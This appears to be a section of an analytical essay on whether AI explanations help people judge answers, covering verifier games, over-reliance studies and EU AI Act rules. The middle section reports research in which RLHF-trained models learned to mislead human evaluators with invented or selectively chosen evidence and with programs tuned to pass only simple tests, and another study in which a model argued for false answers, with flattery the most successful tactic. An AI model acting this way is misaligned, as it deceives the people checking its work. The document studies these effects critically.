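Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. The translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier when the solver's answer is right and penalised for convincing it when the answer is wrong. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent with the translator and 57.0 per cent without it, compared with 22.3 per cent in their own version of the original game.

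Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the model's reasoning, because the translation's argument for the answer may have nothing to do with how the solver found it. They ran no tests with people, so it isn't known whether people find the translations easier to check.

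A later study, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), suggests that how well such methods work depends heavily on how hard the question is. It used small AI models as stand-ins for human checkers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model Haiku rarely accepted a false initial answer unchanged. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, though another pair of models did better.

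Better tools can help people check hard questions, but *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that they only move the limit of what people can verify, since somebody still has to operate the tool, interpret its output and trust it. A proof checker's kernel checks the steps of a formal proof regardless of who wrote them, so the paper is wrong about the steps when it says that people who can't read a long AI-written proof have to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the warning that a specification may itself be wrong applies to any tool.

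### Training a model to win approval

The prover-verifier game uses an answer key to determine which solutions should be convincing. Many developers instead train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects readers.

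In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. A reader with access to the text had three minutes to judge whether the choice was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

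| Task | Readers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, reward specific to the task | 35 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, general reward | 35 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely improved at either task. For the texts, they had learned to argue more consistently, using invented or selectively chosen evidence. For the programs, they were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests in a set, because the students mostly wrote two or three simple tests. One program from the trained model passed every test a student thought of, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

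Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that bugs in the training had probably caused much of this. The software had cut most of the texts so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left, and the reward model never saw the texts at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, but it may learn to give answers that sound correct.

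When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with complete texts, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of a realistic design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human readers. Their criticism is also weaker for the programs, where the software cut about a third of the problems. The numbers in the table are still evidence about people, who accepted more wrong answers once a model had learned to sound right, but the criticism undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions.

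### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate their understanding even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for how things work than for film plots or facts such as the names of capital cities.

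Writing out the steps of an explanation is a crude test of whether someone can rebuild it. People who only read the explanation never take that test, so they can keep feeling that they understand it even if they couldn't rebuild it. Longer explanations can also increase people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People were more confident when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length made the answers no more accurate.

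Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both the feeling and the judgement. They gave people difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The five groups, of 25 people each, differed in the explanation they saw. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column gives the share of responses that called the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

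| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for the answer after R1 had finished, so they could match how R1 had reached its answer only by luck. Yet people found these arguments the most helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, and R1's own reasoning the least helpful. Written reasoning isn't always faithful either, but R1's at least came from the model that gave the answer.

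People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. When people saw arguments on both sides, those who found them helpful judged more accurately than those who didn't. The feeling of understanding is therefore an unreliable sign of whether someone has judged an answer correctly.

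Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". The table supports this only in part, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw none. The advantage of two-sided arguments is also uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and with so few, a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be chance.

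Readers can also overlook signs of quality in the text. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured 57 features of AI explanations in a quiz that people played alongside several AI systems. In 72 per cent of cases, an AI rater's score for the coherence of the reasoning correctly predicted whether the answer was right. But the players' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation quoted the question, which shows little more than that the system has read it. One player said, "I trust [System 1's] citation more".

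### Following the advice

*Over-reliance* means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. They judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. Working with the AI improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

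Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. If an AI system says that 1,001 is not prime because 7 × 143 = 1,001, anyone can check the multiplication. If it says instead that it noticed a pattern in the digits, the reader may learn something about the system but is no better able to judge the answer. Many explanations of AI systems are of the second kind, such as highlighting the words in a beer review that influenced the system's output.

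In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five maze studies with 731 participants. In a difficult maze, people relied less on wrong suggestions when an explanation made the suggestion quick to check. In an easy maze, where they could check the suggestion anyway, the explanation made little difference. Explanations that were hard to read helped less, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

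This fits the prover-verifier result, since the game helped people judge solutions faster and more accurately. It is harder to reconcile with Palod and colleagues' results, in which people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged correctly 46.7 per cent of the time without an explanation and 58.9 per cent with the full reasoning. Fok and Weld could reply that even these people may have been able to check a few steps. The groups were also small, and 46.7 per cent is worse than guessing, so part of the gain may be noise.

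People who can't check an answer may still learn how reliable the adviser is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short conversations. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

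In the last conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student over 95 per cent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 61 per cent of the time if it had been wrong in all four. The researchers chose a last question that each student was unsure about, which probably made persuasion easier. Average confidence on that question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while accuracy fell from 51 to 47 per cent.

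Later experiments removed the feedback. Across the study, when people learned the answers, they followed a reliably right model 67 per cent of the time and a reliably wrong one 21 per cent of the time. When they didn't, they followed the right model 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. The conversations alone had not given people enough to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Learning the answers helped because it gave them evidence from outside the explanation.

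Being right gave the model little advantage. In the first experiment, it won the last conversation 82 per cent of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76 per cent when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were initially confident. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

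AI systems are now more persuasive than most people who persuade for a living. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't show that the AI's arguments were bad. But when a reader finds such a system's argument convincing, that is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than if a poor speaker had made it.

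People can also rely on AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI system judged whether statements were lies, a task at which such systems have outperformed people. The more confident the system was, the more people departed from its judgement, especially when it called a statement a lie. This was partly because they overestimated how well they could spot lies themselves, and they may also have been reluctant to accuse anyone. Their changes either made the results worse or had no effect, so a general warning to trust AI less would not have helped them.

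### Would experts do better?

Most of these readers were not experts, and they had little time. Kirchner and colleagues' checkers had 45 seconds. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes for a text of several thousand words, so few of them could have read all of it. An expert with a week could test an explanation on examples or compare it with a known case, as mathematicians do with proofs. These results may therefore understate how useful explanations can be.

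There is a theoretical reason to expect experts to gain more. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models an explanation as a search for something the listener already knows. The explainer tries concepts one at a time until one is familiar, then builds from it to the new idea. In the simplest case, if the explainer has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, the search takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average. If the explainer has 1,000 concepts, sharing 99 of them instead of 9 cuts the average from 100 attempts to 10.

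Each failed attempt at explanation makes it seem less likely that the explainer and listener have much in common, so both may reasonably give up even if they are honest and able. The listener then has to trust the explainer or do without the result. Truong and colleagues point out that trust is a poor substitute for understanding, because a person who only trusts a result can't apply it independently or adapt it. Their model makes explanation easier than it is in practice, since it assumes that the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. Real listeners get lost, and they can find the wrong links as convincing as the right ones.

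Palod and colleagues' data give some support to the idea that knowledge helps. People who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 47.4 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation, and 64.0 per cent with arguments on both sides. People who said they already knew the solution judged 80 per cent correctly without an explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. So explanations may most help readers who know enough to check an argument but can't reliably judge the answer without one. Many experts are in that position when an AI system works at the edge of their field.

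Experience doesn't protect people reliably, though. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run the code but still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training. Experience with AI seems to change which explanations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. Among those with no AI experience, written explanations led 76.7 per cent to switch when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. Bar charts misled experienced people most often, with 59.0 per cent switching when the AI was wrong. These results concern experience with AI, whereas the argument about experts is mainly about knowledge of the subject.

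The explanations in many experiments may also be worse than they need to be. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Hoffman's review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations, and few offered the most useful kind, which let people interact with the system and adapt what it showed them.

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that experts should spend their time testing AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They call this "verification", though it is closer to gathering evidence of fit. An advantage of such testing is that a persuasive explanation can't influence a measured outcome. But a doctor can learn from it only how often a system is right about similar patients. To find out whether the system has missed something about a particular patient, the doctor still needs reasons that can be examined.

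The objection about experts is partly right, because the experiments are poor evidence about specialists with plenty of time. They are better evidence about the many professionals who have a few minutes for each decision. They are also good evidence about developers' own tests, since the ratings used in training often come from people in a hurry.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two different requirements for explanations. Article 13 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limitations.

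In Article 13, "interpret" refers to understanding, and "use it appropriately" refers to something like warranted trust. The experiments suggest that a developer could easily support understanding in a way that harms warranted trust, by adding explanations that users like and that make them accept wrong answers. The information about accuracy is more useful for deciding how far to rely on a system. Article 13 doesn't require that users be able to verify a particular output.

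Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

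The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to keep its original date. But the postponement also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before the new dates.

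The words "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 require an explanation that the person can understand. The account of the system's "role" must also be accurate, but mainly about what the organisation did. A bank can meet much of this requirement from its own records, by saying that it used a credit score and refused every applicant below a certain number. Explaining why the applicant's score was low is much harder. If the bank asks an AI system to write that part of the letter, the applicant may receive a clear paragraph about low income when the score depended on something else. Neither the applicant nor the bank could discover this by reading the letter. Someone would have to change the income in the application and see whether the score changed.
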